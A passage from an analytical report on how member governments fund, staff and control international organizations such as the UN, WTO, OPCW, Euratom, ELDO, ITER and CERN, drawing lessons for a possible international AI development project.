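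Like counts of punishments, some of what followed fits two explanations, in this case obedience to Washington and lack of cash. The Assembly's peacekeeping budget for 2026–27 was 10 per cent lower than the one before, and Guterres proposed to abolish some high-level posts and downgrade 14 others. An organization with no cash would probably have cut expensive posts and missions whatever Washington wanted, and Guterres had launched his reform programme well before the notes went out.

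Demands that would not save the UN any money are a better test. According to the Global Observatory's article, the UN was unlikely to give up single-donor funds. Human Rights Watch's *UN Official Would Reject US Funds with Discriminatory Conditions* (2026) reports that a UN official was prepared to turn American money down after Washington extended its ban on funding groups that promote abortion to UN agencies and added restrictions on work about gender and discrimination. Guterres called the American debt "non-negotiable" in Arab News' *UN’s Guterres says money owed by US is ‘non-negotiable’* (2026). His defiance is weaker evidence than it sounds, because he was due to leave office at the end of the year and needed nothing further from Washington, while a candidate to succeed him would need to avoid an American veto.

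Other governments also resisted. On the day it changed the credit rule, the Assembly approved money for the UN force in Lebanon by 137 votes to 4, with the United States, the UN's largest debtor, voting against. China's delegate had told the budget committee in May that payments must not come "with strings attached", though China's own late payments had added to the shortage.

### Leaving

Leaving an organization is a harsher threat than withholding dues, but a government can no longer make that threat once it has left, and it gives up its vote when it stops paying dues as a member. A government that stays but owes money can trade payment for concessions year after year.

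UNESCO is the clearest test of whether threatening to withhold money works, because American law made the withholding automatic. Two statutes from the early 1990s prohibited payments to any UN agency that admitted Palestine as a full member. Governments knew this when they voted to admit Palestine to UNESCO in October 2011, by 107 to 14 with 52 abstentions. The United States then stopped paying its dues, which were 22 per cent of the total, and lost its vote there two years later. It eventually left, as it had in 1984, and rejoined in 2023. Palestine was still a member in July 2025, when the United States announced a third departure for the end of 2026.

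The threat of losing American money was therefore credible, but it did not stop UNESCO's members from admitting Palestine. The decision belonged to the members, and UNESCO's officials could not have refused it. Within days Ban Ki-moon, then Secretary-General, publicly warned the Palestinians against seeking admission to other UN agencies because those agencies would lose money, and Palestinian leaders dropped the idea for the time being. The cut-off may have worked better as a warning to other agencies than as a punishment of UNESCO.

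The WHO lost more when the United States left. Washington gave notice in January 2025, and the withdrawal took effect a year later. The WHO cut its planned budget for 2026–27 by about a fifth, to 4.2 billion dollars, and its staff by roughly a quarter. Wiredesk's *US begins process to pay $725m to UN* (2026) attributes the job losses to the American departure. Other donors were also reducing health aid, so the withdrawal was probably the largest cause but not the only one.

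The WHO was especially exposed because its growth since the budget freeze of the 1990s had come from voluntary contributions. Most US funding was voluntary too. An organization can keep claiming unpaid dues as a debt, but a donor that stops giving owes it nothing. In May 2025 the WHO's remaining members agreed to raise their dues by a fifth, which replaced part of the loss.

In January 2026 the White House went further and announced that the United States would leave or stop funding 66 international bodies, 31 of them in the UN system. Bodies with their own membership would lose a member. Many of the UN entities have no separate membership to leave, so for them the announcement amounts to a promise to withhold money. Some of these entities receive part of their money from the UN's regular budget, for which the United States still owes its share.

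The list also included the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Its indirect funding through two UN bodies could make the Panel harder to defund, but could not keep the United States participating.

### Earmarking

A donor that wants control without a public quarrel can give generously and specify what the money is for. Unlike withholding, earmarking may increase the organization's income. A member can fall behind on its dues and still fund the programmes it likes, which Chen, in PassBlue's article, called "a la carte financing".

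In *Earmarked Funding and the Control–Performance Trade-Off in International Development Organizations* (2023), Mirko Heinzel, Ben Cormier and Bernhard Reinsberg compared thousands of World Bank projects approved between 1990 and 2020 and found that those with earmarked money were less cost-effective and performed worse. They attribute this to the additional donor reporting that earmarked money requires, which leaves staff less time to supervise projects.

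Suppose the Locust Office spends 10 million dollars a year in one region. If the money comes from the general budget, one annual report costing 150,000 dollars is enough. If the money comes from eight donors and each wants a separate report, eight such reports cost 1.2 million dollars, or 12 per cent of the money. Each donor is asking for something reasonable and sees only its own report.

Some of the gap in performance could come from the projects themselves, because donors may earmark money for difficult places or for projects the Bank would not otherwise have chosen. Organizations may still have good reason to accept earmarked money, since a project that works less well may be better than no project. Many UN agencies also lack the large income of their own that the Bank can fall back on.

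Earmarking is also an uncertain means of control, since Heldt and colleagues found that it was one cause of slack at the UN Office on Drugs and Crime. A donor may know in detail how the Office spent that donor's grant, even though no government knows what the Office as a whole is doing.

### The International Atomic Energy Agency

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, relies on both dues and voluntary contributions. Its regular budget is a little over 400 million euros a year, and the United States pays about a quarter of the dues. Dues cover most of the cost of routine inspections. Voluntary contributions pay for much of the agency's work on protecting nuclear material from theft and for most of the help it gives poorer countries with nuclear technology. Contributions for that help go into a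 fund with an annual target of somewhat under 100 million euros. The agency also needed voluntary money to monitor the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

This division protects inspections, the agency's most sensitive task, because no donor can stop them in a friendly country by cancelling a grant. But dues also tend to hold the budget down, because every member pays and many would rather pay less. From the mid-1980s until 2003, the IAEA's members allowed no real growth in its regular budget, while the amount of nuclear material it had to inspect kept rising.

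People often propose the IAEA as a model for governing AI, as Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then leaders of OpenAI, did in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). These proposals tend to focus more on the agency's inspection powers than on its funding. An AI agency with the same powers and a frozen budget would have the right to enter any site on its list but might not have enough inspectors to visit them all.

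### Dependent but not obedient

A budget crisis shows that an international organization depends on its funders, but not that its officials obey them. Whether officials obey depends partly on whether they can find other funders.

After the United States stopped paying in 2011, UNESCO found other funders. When the United States announced its third departure, in July 2025, the director-general, Audrey Azoulay, said that American money made up about 8 per cent of the total budget and that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018. The 2011 cut-off hurt UNESCO badly, but it made the next one much less dangerous and left Washington with much less leverage over the organization.

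New donors bring conditions of their own, however, so an organization that replaces one dominant payer with another is no freer than before. The Chinese fund in the Secretary-General's office pays for peacekeeping training and mediation, and if American dues keep shrinking, the UN will have more reason to accept such money. John Bass, a senior State Department official, argued for rejoining UNESCO in 2023 partly on the ground that American absence helped China.

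An international organization gains freedom when it replaces one funder with many, provided that they want different things and none can ruin it by leaving. The UN refugee agency, which has about twenty funders and an outspoken staff, is an example. Officials can use this independence to pursue the organization's mandate or their own preferences. A government that withholds money to bring an organization into line may push it to seek a wider range of donors.

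## Appointments, dismissals and informal influence

Officials facing a budget cut can look for other funders, but they have less defence against governments that decide who holds their jobs. Governments influence staffing openly through elections, reappointments and dismissals. A government can also exert influence informally, by getting one of its nationals into a useful post or letting staff guess what the government wants. Members can use these methods together to keep an organization to its purpose, but a single member can also use them to divert it.

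### Choosing heads and reserving posts

The closer the voting rule is to unanimity, the more easily one determined member can block an appointment. A candidate for UN Secretary-General needs the Security Council's recommendation. In 1996 fourteen of the Council's fifteen members voted to give Boutros Boutros-Ghali a second term, but the United States vetoed the recommendation. The WTO chooses its head by consensus. In late 2020 the United States held up the appointment of Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, a former Nigerian finance minister, and dropped its opposition only after Joe Biden had won the presidency, according to Third World Network.

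Powerful governments also treat some posts below the top as their own. The Global Observatory's *Why Race and Gender Matter in National Monopolies at the UN* (2024) lists four examples in the UN secretariat: peacekeeping for France, political affairs for the United States, counter-terrorism for Russia and humanitarian affairs for the United Kingdom. The UN Charter reserves none of these posts for any country and forbids staff to take instructions from any government.

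Kleine (2018), in *Keeping tabs on your cooperating partners*, describes such fiefdoms as a possible trade, where each government tolerates the others' influence over the parts of the organization they value most. A reserved post is therefore capture only if its holder puts the home government ahead of the organization's purpose.

### The Appellate Body

When one WTO member complains that another has broken trade rules, a panel hears the case. Until 2019 the loser could appeal to the Appellate Body, which had seven judges on four-year terms, renewable once. Three of them heard each appeal. A ruling took effect unless every member, including the winner, agreed to reject it, so the members had almost no way to overturn one. But any single member could block a judge's appointment.

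The United States accuses the judges of the WTO's Appellate Body of inventing obligations. The longest quarrel was over "zeroing", a method of calculating how far a foreign firm is selling below its home price. Suppose a firm sells steel for 100 at home and sends one shipment to the United States at 90 and another at 110. On average, it is not undercutting its home price. An investigator who uses zeroing counts the first shipment as 10 too cheap and the second as 0, which gives an average margin of 5 and can justify a duty. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against this method. American officials replied that negotiators had never agreed to ban it, and that the WTO's treaty forbids rulings that add to members' obligations.

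They also complained that the judges missed deadlines, treated earlier rulings as binding precedent and finished cases after their terms had expired. RFD-TV's *WTO Appeals Paralysis Weakens Global Agricultural Trade Enforcement* adds rulings against American cotton subsidies and export credit guarantees to these grievances. In late 2026 the United States was still citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

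That count comes from the complainant. Trade agreements are vague in places because the negotiators could not agree, and when a judge has to decide what such a clause means, the losing side can usually call the result a new obligation. But the deadlines were clear, and the judges missed them.

In 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term on the WTO's Appellate Body to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean judge, citing rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every appointment, and the bench shrank as terms ran out. In 2019 David Walker, New Zealand's ambassador, drafted a decision restating the limits that Washington said the judges had ignored. The United States rejected it, arguing that judges who had disregarded the rules once would not obey them when restated. On 10 December 2019 the terms of two of the last three judges ended, leaving too few to hear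 appeals.

Howse notes in *Unappealable but not Unappealing* that the Biden administration did not lift the block and wanted members to reconsider appeals as part of a wider reform. Three presidents, from both parties, have obstructed the court, so any wish by Trump to gridlock the WTO can explain only part of what happened.

### The WTO without an appeals court

A government that loses a WTO case can now appeal to the Appellate Body, which has no judges, so the panel's ruling never takes effect. Members had done this 25 times by September 2026, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026). *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional* (Kanth, 2026) reports that the United States appealed in February against a ruling on tax credits in its Inflation Reduction Act, and blocked new judges for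 the 95th time at the same meeting. On 24 November Colombia proposed filling the vacancies for the 102nd time, on behalf of 132 of the WTO's 166 members, and the United States refused again.

Okonjo-Iweala called the belief that the system no longer works "the biggest, most frustrating myth", according to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026). Some members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree to send appeals against each other to arbitrators. It had 61 members in March 2026 and had completed two appeals, according to EIN Presswire's *DG cites MPIA as "practical, confidence-building bridge" pending dispute reform deal*. In the previous two years, members had also let five panel rulings stand without appeal and settled eight other disputes themselves.

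Less encouragingly, members brought only 55 new cases between the paralysis and October 2026, or about eight a year, compared with about 24 a year in the WTO's first 25 years. The earlier rate is an estimate. The WTO numbers its disputes in order, and a complaint that Brazil pursued in 2026 is number 646, which implies roughly 590 cases before the paralysis. Governments may be bringing fewer cases because they cannot count on a binding result, or because more of them now retaliate without going to a court.

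### Why both camps claim the case

For two decades, no government could overturn a ruling without the winner's consent. People who fear runaway autonomy argue that the United States closed the court because this rule left it no milder remedy. People who fear member states point out that one government has disabled a court that 132 others want back. Each side is right about one of the two voting rules, since the rule on rulings protected the judges from the whole membership, while the rule on appointments let any single member block them.

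But the members could correct the judges, because three-quarters of them can adopt a binding interpretation of the trade agreements. They never used this power against a ruling, which could mean either approval or deadlock, as with the European Court's rulings on free movement. The 132 sponsors suggest approval, although a government can want a court back without liking all its past decisions. The case is therefore weak evidence of runaway autonomy, because the members never jointly tried and failed to stop the judges.

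The United States' blocking of appointments to the WTO Appellate Body is good evidence that a single member can weaken an organization. It is less clearly evidence of capture, because the United States has obtained an empty court rather than one that rules in its favour. It can still block rulings it loses by appealing them to that empty court. Before the breakdown, the judges may have been lenient towards Washington. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2021) cites earlier research in which WTO adjudicators sometimes avoided ruling against the United States so as not to anger it.

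Appellate Body judges were easier to pressure because their terms were renewable and ended even when no successor had been appointed. A judge who wants a second term has reason to worry about who will vote on it. The European Court of Human Rights removed that worry in 2010 by moving to a single nine-year term. But that change would not have saved the Appellate Body, because the United States blocked new judges as well as second terms. A rule that judges stay until they are replaced, as at the International Court of Justice, would have kept the seats filled, but it would also have let any government that liked the existing judges keep them there indefinitely by blocking their successors.

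### The removal of José Bustani

José Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical sites and oversees the destruction of stockpiles. In May 2000, a year before his term ended, its members reappointed him by acclamation until May 2005. In February 2002 the United States, a major funder, asked him to resign, accusing him of poor financial management, secrecy and damaging staff morale. Bustani later said that the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the chemical weapons treaty, which would have opened the country to his inspectors a year before the American invasion.

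The ILO Administrative Tribunal's *Judgment No. 2232* records two votes. In March 2002 the United States proposed a motion of no confidence in Director-General José Bustani at the OPCW's Executive Council. Seventeen members supported it, 5 opposed it and 18 abstained, so it fell short of the required 28 votes, two-thirds of all 41 members. The United States then called a special session of the full membership, which dismissed Bustani on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

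Much of the contrast comes from how the two bodies treated abstentions. In the Council an abstention had the same effect as a vote against. In the full conference only votes for and against counted, so the April motion passed with 48 votes out of 55, or 87 per cent. The March motion would have passed under the conference's rule, with 17 votes out of 22, or 77 per cent. The April motion would have failed under the Council's rule, because fewer than half of the states taking part supported it.

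Formally, the members removed Bustani together, but the initiative and the pressure came from the United States. Bustani told the tribunal that Washington had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed, and the judges found that the conference "felt bound" to dismiss him at American insistence. The 43 governments that abstained could have stopped the dismissal by voting against it. A powerful member can prevail without majority support if enough of the others abstain.

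The tribunal, which hears employment cases for many international organizations, ruled for Bustani in July 2003. The OPCW had argued that the decision to dismiss him was political and so outside the tribunal's jurisdiction. The judges answered that ending an official's contract early is an administrative act whatever the motive, and that a fixed term exists to protect the head's independence. Members could dismiss a head for grave misconduct, but only after a fair hearing before an impartial body, which Bustani never had.

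Bustani had not asked for his job back. He won his lost salary up to May 2005, 50,000 euros in moral damages and 5,000 euros in costs. He had claimed a million euros in moral damages, which he meant to give to the OPCW's aid programme for developing countries. The OPCW paid, so the cost fell on all its members, including those that had voted against the dismissal. A ruling that comes a year after the dismissal and costs the instigator so little will not deter a government that is determined to remove an organization's head.

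The ruling could also make it harder for members to act together against a director who has escaped their control. The casenote *The Bustani Case Before the ILOAT* points to the difficulty that a head is both an employee and a political officeholder. Members can usually vote out a politician they have lost confidence in, but they cannot dismiss an employee that way. Suppose the Locust Office's director ignores a vote and keeps the planes watching farmers. The members would probably have grounds for dismissal, but they would need to hold a hearing first, and the director would control the fleet in the meantime.

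### Influence over loans

The United States has about a sixth of the votes at the IMF and the World Bank, too few to pass anything alone. Researchers have therefore looked for its influence in the policy conditions attached to loans, since the records show which borrowers had to accept more of them.

*The Scope of IMF Conditionality* (Stone 2008) uses the Fund's own records to test two theories. If the IMF were a runaway agency trying to enlarge its role, it should impose the most conditions on the countries least able to refuse. Stone found that it did not, which counts against Vaubel's side of the argument. If the United States controlled the IMF, its friends should get easier terms. They did, but only when a country mattered to Washington and was desperate enough to ask for its help; in ordinary cases the staff decided.

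Stone explains this with two sets of rules. Formal rules govern the institution most of the time, but an informal understanding lets the most powerful member intervene when something urgent is at stake. Other members tolerate these interventions because they are occasional. Such influence is capture, but because it is intermittent, an average over all loans would make it look small.

In *Pleasing the Principal*, Clark and Dolan (2021) compared the conditions on World Bank loans with how borrowers voted at the UN. Governments that voted with the United States had to make fewer domestic reforms, in fewer and less sensitive areas. Clark and Dolan found no evidence that these governments traded their votes for American help with a loan. They suggest instead that the Bank's staff design programmes they expect Washington to accept. Liu's interviewees described the same kind of anticipation, which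 involves no order that an auditor could find.

Governments that vote with the United States may also have adopted more of the policies the Bank recommends, which would leave the Bank with less to ask of them. A statistical comparison can control for this only to the extent that it measures those policies well. Winter et al. (2025), in *Reassessing World Bank conditionality*, raise the different problem that much of this research uses the number of conditions to judge how demanding a loan is. By that measure, a promise to publish the budget counts as much as a promise to sell the railways. Clark and Dolan's evidence on subject areas partly answers that objection.

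Some of this influence is overt. Malis and colleagues repeat an account in which Zimbabwe changed its position at the Security Council in 1992 after opposing an American-backed resolution on Iraq and facing new IMF conditions.

### Nationality and shadowing

The UN's yearbooks list the holders of about 80 of the most senior posts in its secretariat, and researchers have traced their nationalities from 1947 to 2007. Relative to population, the most over-represented countries were Finland, Sweden, Norway, New Zealand and Ireland. Sweden had about 0.1 per cent of the world's people and 4.3 per cent of the posts, while China had about 1 per cent of the posts. The United States' share fell from over 30 per cent in the early years, but its allies gained most of what it lost. Western Europe, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand together held 41 per cent of the posts in 1965 and 45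 per cent in 2005, while their share of world population fell from 18 to 13 per cent.

Diplomatic effort best predicted a country's share of senior posts. Each additional percentage point of the world's embassies was associated with an additional 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points of those posts. These figures don't measure whether countries with more posts had more influence over decisions. Few people think Finland controls the UN, and governments may simply trust Nordic officials to be fair.

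The more serious cases involve staff who keep working for their own governments. In 1985 a US Senate committee claimed that about a quarter of the Soviet citizens in the UN secretariat were intelligence officers. In 1999 the Washington Post reported that American intelligence had used the equipment of UNSCOM, the commission inspecting Iraq's weapons, to intercept Iraqi military communications. This closely fits the definition of capture, since one member was using an inspection body for its own spying. UNSCOM's successor employed its inspectors directly instead of borrowing them from governments.

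Kleine worries that when governments suspect each other of informal influence and cannot check, each will add influence of its own, leaving the organization with staff of rival loyalties. In 1967 the German agriculture ministry noted that France, Italy and the Netherlands were keeping in close touch with their nationals in the European Commission, and the committee it was writing for recommended that Germany do the same. When other governments came to see Jacques Delors, the Commission's French president from 1985 to 1995, as too close to French interests, the other commissioners enlarged their own offices. The average commissioner's personal staff grew from 14 in the 1970s to 25 by 1989.

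Kleine compares this with coalition governments, in which one party often places a junior minister in a department that another party runs. The Commission has used the same method. From the 1960s, the top civil servant in a department was expected to have a different nationality from the commissioner in charge, and the deputies a different one from the top civil servant. At the Locust Office, the members might let a national of the richest member run flight planning, provided a deputy from a poor farming country saw every plan before take-off.

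The pattern could be a way to share out jobs fairly. Kleine doubts this because compatriots do serve as commissioner and deputy in the same area, which a fair-shares rule would prevent. The argument is based on evidence from one unusually powerful bureaucracy, and Kleine offers it as a plausibility test. Shadowing also requires money and qualified people, so large, rich states can do more of it. As a result, it protects these states from each other better than it protects small members from them.

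### Expertise and loyal successors

A large vote share matters less when the staff know their subject. Malis and colleagues explain this with a model of a development bank whose staff want to fund as many projects as possible and dislike being outvoted. The staff therefore recommend some mediocre projects that the most powerful member wants, and the other members tolerate this because that member provides much of the funding. But each of the other members also weighs the staff's assessment of a project against its own prior beliefs, and relies on the assessment more when the staff are more accurate.

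Suppose, with invented numbers, that members expect a typical project to be worth 3, and an honest staff assessment puts the powerful member's favourite at −5. If the members give that assessment a weight of 0.2, they value the project at

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × (−5) = 1.4,

and they may well approve it. If the staff have earned a weight of 0.8, the value is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.4, and the powerful member has to find the votes against the wishes of nearly everyone else. One awkward implication is that the powerful member may leave if the staff become too good at their jobs. The paper is a preliminary draft and tests none of this on data. Research on four development banks does point the same way, since the staff's own ratings of a country's institutions explained lending better than donors' strategic interests did. Staff who anticipate what Washington wants could let that colour their ratings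 too, however.

Replacing a head is also an unreliable way to change what an organization does. The United States vetoed a second term for Boutros-Ghali as UN Secretary-General, but his successor, Kofi Annan, called the invasion of Iraq illegal in 2004. Replacing the climate panel's chair in 2002 brought the United States a similar result. A new head inherits the staff, the mandate and the other members' expectations, and once the election is over, states can no longer threaten to block it.

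A government can gain more influence by changing who the experts are. Data on more than 1,600 senior UN appointments between 1950 and 2022 show that populist governments are more likely than others to nominate under-qualified people, but only when they govern powerful states. Poorer countries need qualified people in the posts they get.

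## How joint technical projects have failed and succeeded

Most of the organizations in these studies set rules, lend money, deliver aid or inspect sites. A joint AI project would have to build something, as governments have done together since the 1950s with reactors, rockets, particle accelerators and satellites. In such projects, governments must decide who owns the hardware and who employs the engineers, and the contracts are valuable enough for national industries to fight over. These issues hardly arise at a rule-making body. Success is also easier to recognize, because a rocket either reaches orbit or does not.

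### Euratom and its members' own reactors

Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, started work in 1958 to help six countries develop a nuclear power industry. According to Guzzetti's *A Brief History of European Union Research Policy* (1995), France and West Germany each paid 30 per cent of its research budget, Italy 23, Belgium 9.9, the Netherlands 6.9 and Luxembourg 0.2.

Euratom's two largest contributors were France and Germany. Kastrinos notes in *40 years of Framework Programmes* that both launched national nuclear programmes as soon as Euratom began, and that these competed with it for money, facilities and prestige. The other members suspected that they were paying for research that French and German firms would exploit. They demanded a *juste retour*, or fair return, under which each country would get back roughly what it paid in, as contracts or as laboratories on its territory.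 Euratom ended up with research centres in four countries, and France blamed the fair-return principle for scattering them.

The demand was reasonable for each government, but it spread the money thinly. Euratom's programme for 1963–67 divided 425 million units of account, each worth one US dollar, among 18 objectives. Jules Guéron, its research director, estimated that taking one new type of reactor from the first experiments to a working power station would cost at least 400 million. On that estimate, Euratom could have afforded one reactor and almost nothing else. Its own design, ORGEL, started with 57 million and a share of the 75 million set aside for the Italian centre developing it. Even with all 75 million, ORGEL would have had only a third of what Guéron thought necessary.

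By 1965 costs had risen, and Euratom's executive asked for another 50 million. Ministers gave it 5.5 million and insisted on approving spending month by month, which ruled out new projects. When the executive invited bids to design an ORGEL prototype in 1967, only one consortium replied, the one that had built the experimental reactor. Ministers abandoned ORGEL in June 1969. According to Leny and Orlowski's *The ORGEL Project*, the next step would have been a large prototype.

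Stopping ORGEL may have been the right decision. Electricity companies could already buy American reactors, and nobody had shown that ORGEL would be cheaper. Cheap oil was also hurting nuclear power everywhere. The members' refusal to fund anything new is stronger evidence of weakness. They did not agree on another multi-year programme until 1973.

Euratom's officials tried to assert themselves. The treaty gave them the right to inspect nuclear sites, and in 1961 France was obstructing the inspections. Etienne Hirsch, the Frenchman who headed Euratom, told President Charles de Gaulle that the treaty entitled him to the information. By Hirsch's account, de Gaulle responded by dictating a note that Hirsch's term should not be renewed. A Gaullist replaced him in January 1962, and the settlement of the quarrel gave every government a veto over important decisions.

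Euratom's members cooperated much better on nuclear fusion research than on the reactors they hoped to sell. Commercial fusion was decades away, so no member had an industry to protect. Euratom paid part of the costs of the main national laboratories and coordinated their work. This collaboration later produced the Joint European Torus, a large fusion experiment in England.

### A rocket in national parts

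The European Launcher Development Organization (ELDO) was founded in 1964 to build a rocket that could put satellites into orbit. Britain provided the first of the rocket's three stages, a nuclear missile it had cancelled. France built the second stage, Germany the third and Italy the test satellite. Belgium and the Netherlands also joined, as did Australia, which provided the test range.

ELDO itself controlled little, according to *Reflections on Europe in Space* (Krige and Russo, 1994), a study commissioned by the European Space Agency. Each government managed its own part of the rocket and placed the contracts with its own industry. The budget grew to almost four times the original estimate. Britain and Italy pulled out in 1969, and France and Germany then paid 90 per cent of the cost of an improved version, according to the online encyclopedia daviddarling.info.

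That version flew once, on 5 November 1971, and exploded two and a half minutes after take-off from French Guiana. Badenoch recounts in *Europe goes up with a bang* that the investigators found no fault in the parts themselves and traced the explosion to the way they fitted together. A British company had supplied guidance and control units without explaining them, and the German team that installed them did not know how they worked. One witness recalled that each stage had arrived at the launch site with its own national engineers, who had written their own software to monitor it.

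Invented numbers show why the joints matter so much. Suppose that each of the four parts works 95 per cent of the time and each of the three joints between them works 70 per cent of the time. The rocket succeeds with probability

0.95⁴ × 0.70³ = 0.28.

Making all four parts perfect would raise the chance of success only to 0.34, while making the joints as reliable as the parts would raise it to 0.70. But each government paid for a part, and ELDO, which was responsible for the joints, had too little authority to make the national teams cooperate.

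Governments also had reasons to accept a bad rocket if their own part of it was good. The French stage came from a missile, and work on it helped France develop a way to deliver its own nuclear weapons, according to Inventing Europe's *Europa 2 as collection of national projects*. If members get much of their benefit from building their own parts, they lose less when the joint project fails.

Krige cautions against attributing ELDO's end to the explosions alone. France had decided to lead development of a new launcher, Ariane, and the United States had cancelled a planned joint spacecraft on which ELDO was to do Europe's share of the work. Britain also wanted a single space agency. In 1975 ESA replaced ELDO and its sister organization for space research, ESRO. France used what it had learned from ELDO about how not to run a large project.

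ESA's founding agreement addressed ELDO's lack of authority by putting one country in charge of each expensive programme. That country was the programme's leading supporter and paid the largest share, as France did for Ariane, which first flew successfully in 1979. Governments chose which programmes to join and paid only for those, so members that disliked France's plans could stay out of them, which limited the risk of capture. Only the science programme was compulsory, because governments feared that too few of them would pay for it voluntarily.

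The fair-return principle survived the change. ESRO officials had measured each country's return by dividing its share of the technically interesting contracts by its share of the budget. In the mid-1960s France's ratio was about 2, Italy's about 0.75, and Spain's and Denmark's between 0.3 and 0.4. Spain threatened to leave in 1968 and Denmark in 1970, while Italy refused to pay for two satellites that gave its firms little work. Officials responded by favouring groups of companies that included firms from countries with low returns. An international project may need to waste some money in this way to keep its members.

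### ITER

ITER, a fusion reactor under construction in southern France, has the same division of labour on a much larger scale. Its members are the European Union, the United States, China, Russia, Japan, India and South Korea. They contribute mostly by delivering finished components, which each member's domestic agency orders from its own industry. Europe contributes almost half of the project. Unlike ELDO, ITER has a central organization that oversees the design and assembles the machine on a single site.

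The central organization still had trouble getting the domestic agencies to cooperate. In 2013 a review team led by William Madia, a former director of two American national laboratories, warned that the project was "in a malaise and could drift out of control", according to Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues*. Science (2014) reported that when a domestic agency disagreed with ITER's managers, it sometimes went behind their backs and pressured them through its government's delegates to the ITER Council. Council decisions had to be unanimous, so one delegation could protect its agency. Some of the agencies had problems of their own. Research Professional News' *Bad Iter management puts project at risk, warns report* (2013) describes a separate study by the consultancy Ernst & Young, which judged that Europe's agency had been unfit to operate when it became independent in 2007.

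The reviewers' warning about drifting out of control referred to managers who could not control the project, rather than to runaway autonomy. The members could control the managers. The US Congress was pressing for withdrawal, and the GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, had found that American costs had grown substantially since 2006 and that the international schedule was unreliable. In February 2014 the Council unanimously approved reforms in response to all of Madia's recommendations, according to Fusion Power Associates, an American group that promotes fusion research. The reforms included replacing the director general, Osamu Motojima, and cutting the number of senior managers by at least half. Two years later, in the Department of Energy's *U.S. Participation in the ITER Project* (2016), the energy secretary, Ernest Moniz, recommended that the United States stay only if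 progress and reform continued.

New managers did not prevent further delay. After tests in late 2021, engineers found cracks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shield, which keeps heat away from the reactor's magnets. They had to replace about 23 kilometres of pipe and lift out a section of the reactor that was already in place. The first experiments were postponed from 2025 to 2034, at an extra cost of about 5 billion euros, according to Sözcü's *35 ülke birleşti 23 bin tonluk dev makine yaptı ama çalıştıramıyor*. Under the current plan, the magnets will reach full energy in 2036 and the reactor will use deuterium and tritium, the fuel intended for power stations, in 2039, according to 24tv.ua's *Ключову деталь термоядерного реактора ITER збирали 16 років, але тепер вона прибула*. The total cost is hard to state because each member pays its own suppliers and most of those bills never reach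 the central organization.

Assembly has recently gone faster than planned. In July 2026 workers installed the sixth of nine sections of the reactor core, almost six months early, according to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026). The last of the nine segments of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that will hold the fusion reaction, arrived in October. Europe made five of them and South Korea four, and the European builders drew on the Koreans' experience, according to Genova 24's *Fusion For Energy, l'Europa consegna l'ultimo settore del Vacuum Vessel di Iter* (2026). The schedule had already slipped by nine years, so this is only modest evidence of recovery, but it suggests that in-kind contributions can work once the interfaces are under control.

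In-kind contributions have also made it hard for ITER's members to separate. The EU has imposed sanctions on Russia over the war in Ukraine, yet Russia remains in the project, and Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia — But not in nuclear fusion* (2026) describes Europe's continued reliance on Russian expertise and technology. This dependence protects ITER from a sudden withdrawal, but it also leaves the other members with little leverage over Russia, which supplies parts they need.

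### CERN and its council

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual example of success. Twelve governments founded it by treaty in the early 1950s. Its members pay mainly in cash, in proportion to national income. CERN employs its own staff and owns its accelerators. Each member has one vote on the Council, and no single member can veto the annual budget.

CERN also had an easier task than Euratom or ELDO, because particle physics gave governments no product to sell and few military secrets to protect. Krige points out that countries were willing to put the European programme ahead of their national ones in particle physics, but not in space, where some governments could do without a European programme.

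Of the projects considered here, CERN has also come closest to runaway autonomy. In the early 1960s its budget kept rising. The British Foreign Office concluded that Britain's delegates to the Council could not stop the increases, and proposed that governments agree on a ceiling outside the Council. According to Krige, CERN's management wanted as much money as it could get. It joined forces with a group of officials and scientists at the centre of the Council, and together they outmanoeuvred the British.

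In this case governments lost control of their own delegates, who had come to identify with the laboratory. A government may not realize that its representative on the board has become an advocate for the organization. But the dispute falls short of runaway autonomy, because Britain was one government among many. The others could have supported a ceiling or sent different delegates, but did not.

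Governments remembered the quarrel when they designed ESRO, whose Council resembled CERN's. At Britain's insistence, they capped ESRO's spending over its first eight years at about 306 million dollars. Within that limit, the Council had to agree unanimously on a cap for each three-year period and pass each annual budget by a two-thirds majority.

CERN's Council has since shown that it can say no. In 1996, under pressure from Germany, it cut members' contributions while approving the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's largest accelerator. In 2001, when the collider turned out to cost far more than planned, the Council ordered an outside review. The delegates learned of the overrun late, which made it a case of hidden information, but they could still act on it. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation agreement with Russia, which had never been a member. This would be much harder for ITER, because Russia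 belongs to it.

CERN's example only partly supports central ownership. Institutes in dozens of countries built the collider's detectors in pieces and paid most of the cost, and the pieces worked together. Most of the builders were physicists who wanted to use the finished detector, while ELDO's national teams had much less reason to care about the whole rocket.

### Intelsat and its American manager

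Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, is the only one of these projects that sold a commercial service from early on. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts Intelsat's early history to recommend it as a model for developing artificial general intelligence, so the paper focuses on what worked.

The United States, European governments, Canada, Japan and Australia set up Intelsat in 1964 under temporary agreements. Members invested capital and paid for the service, and they received a return on their investment and access to the technology. Their votes depended on how much international telephone traffic they generated, which gave the United States 60.1 per cent of the vote. COMSAT, a private company that Congress had created, managed the system for the first 15 years and also represented the United States on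 the governing committee, so it was largely supervising itself.

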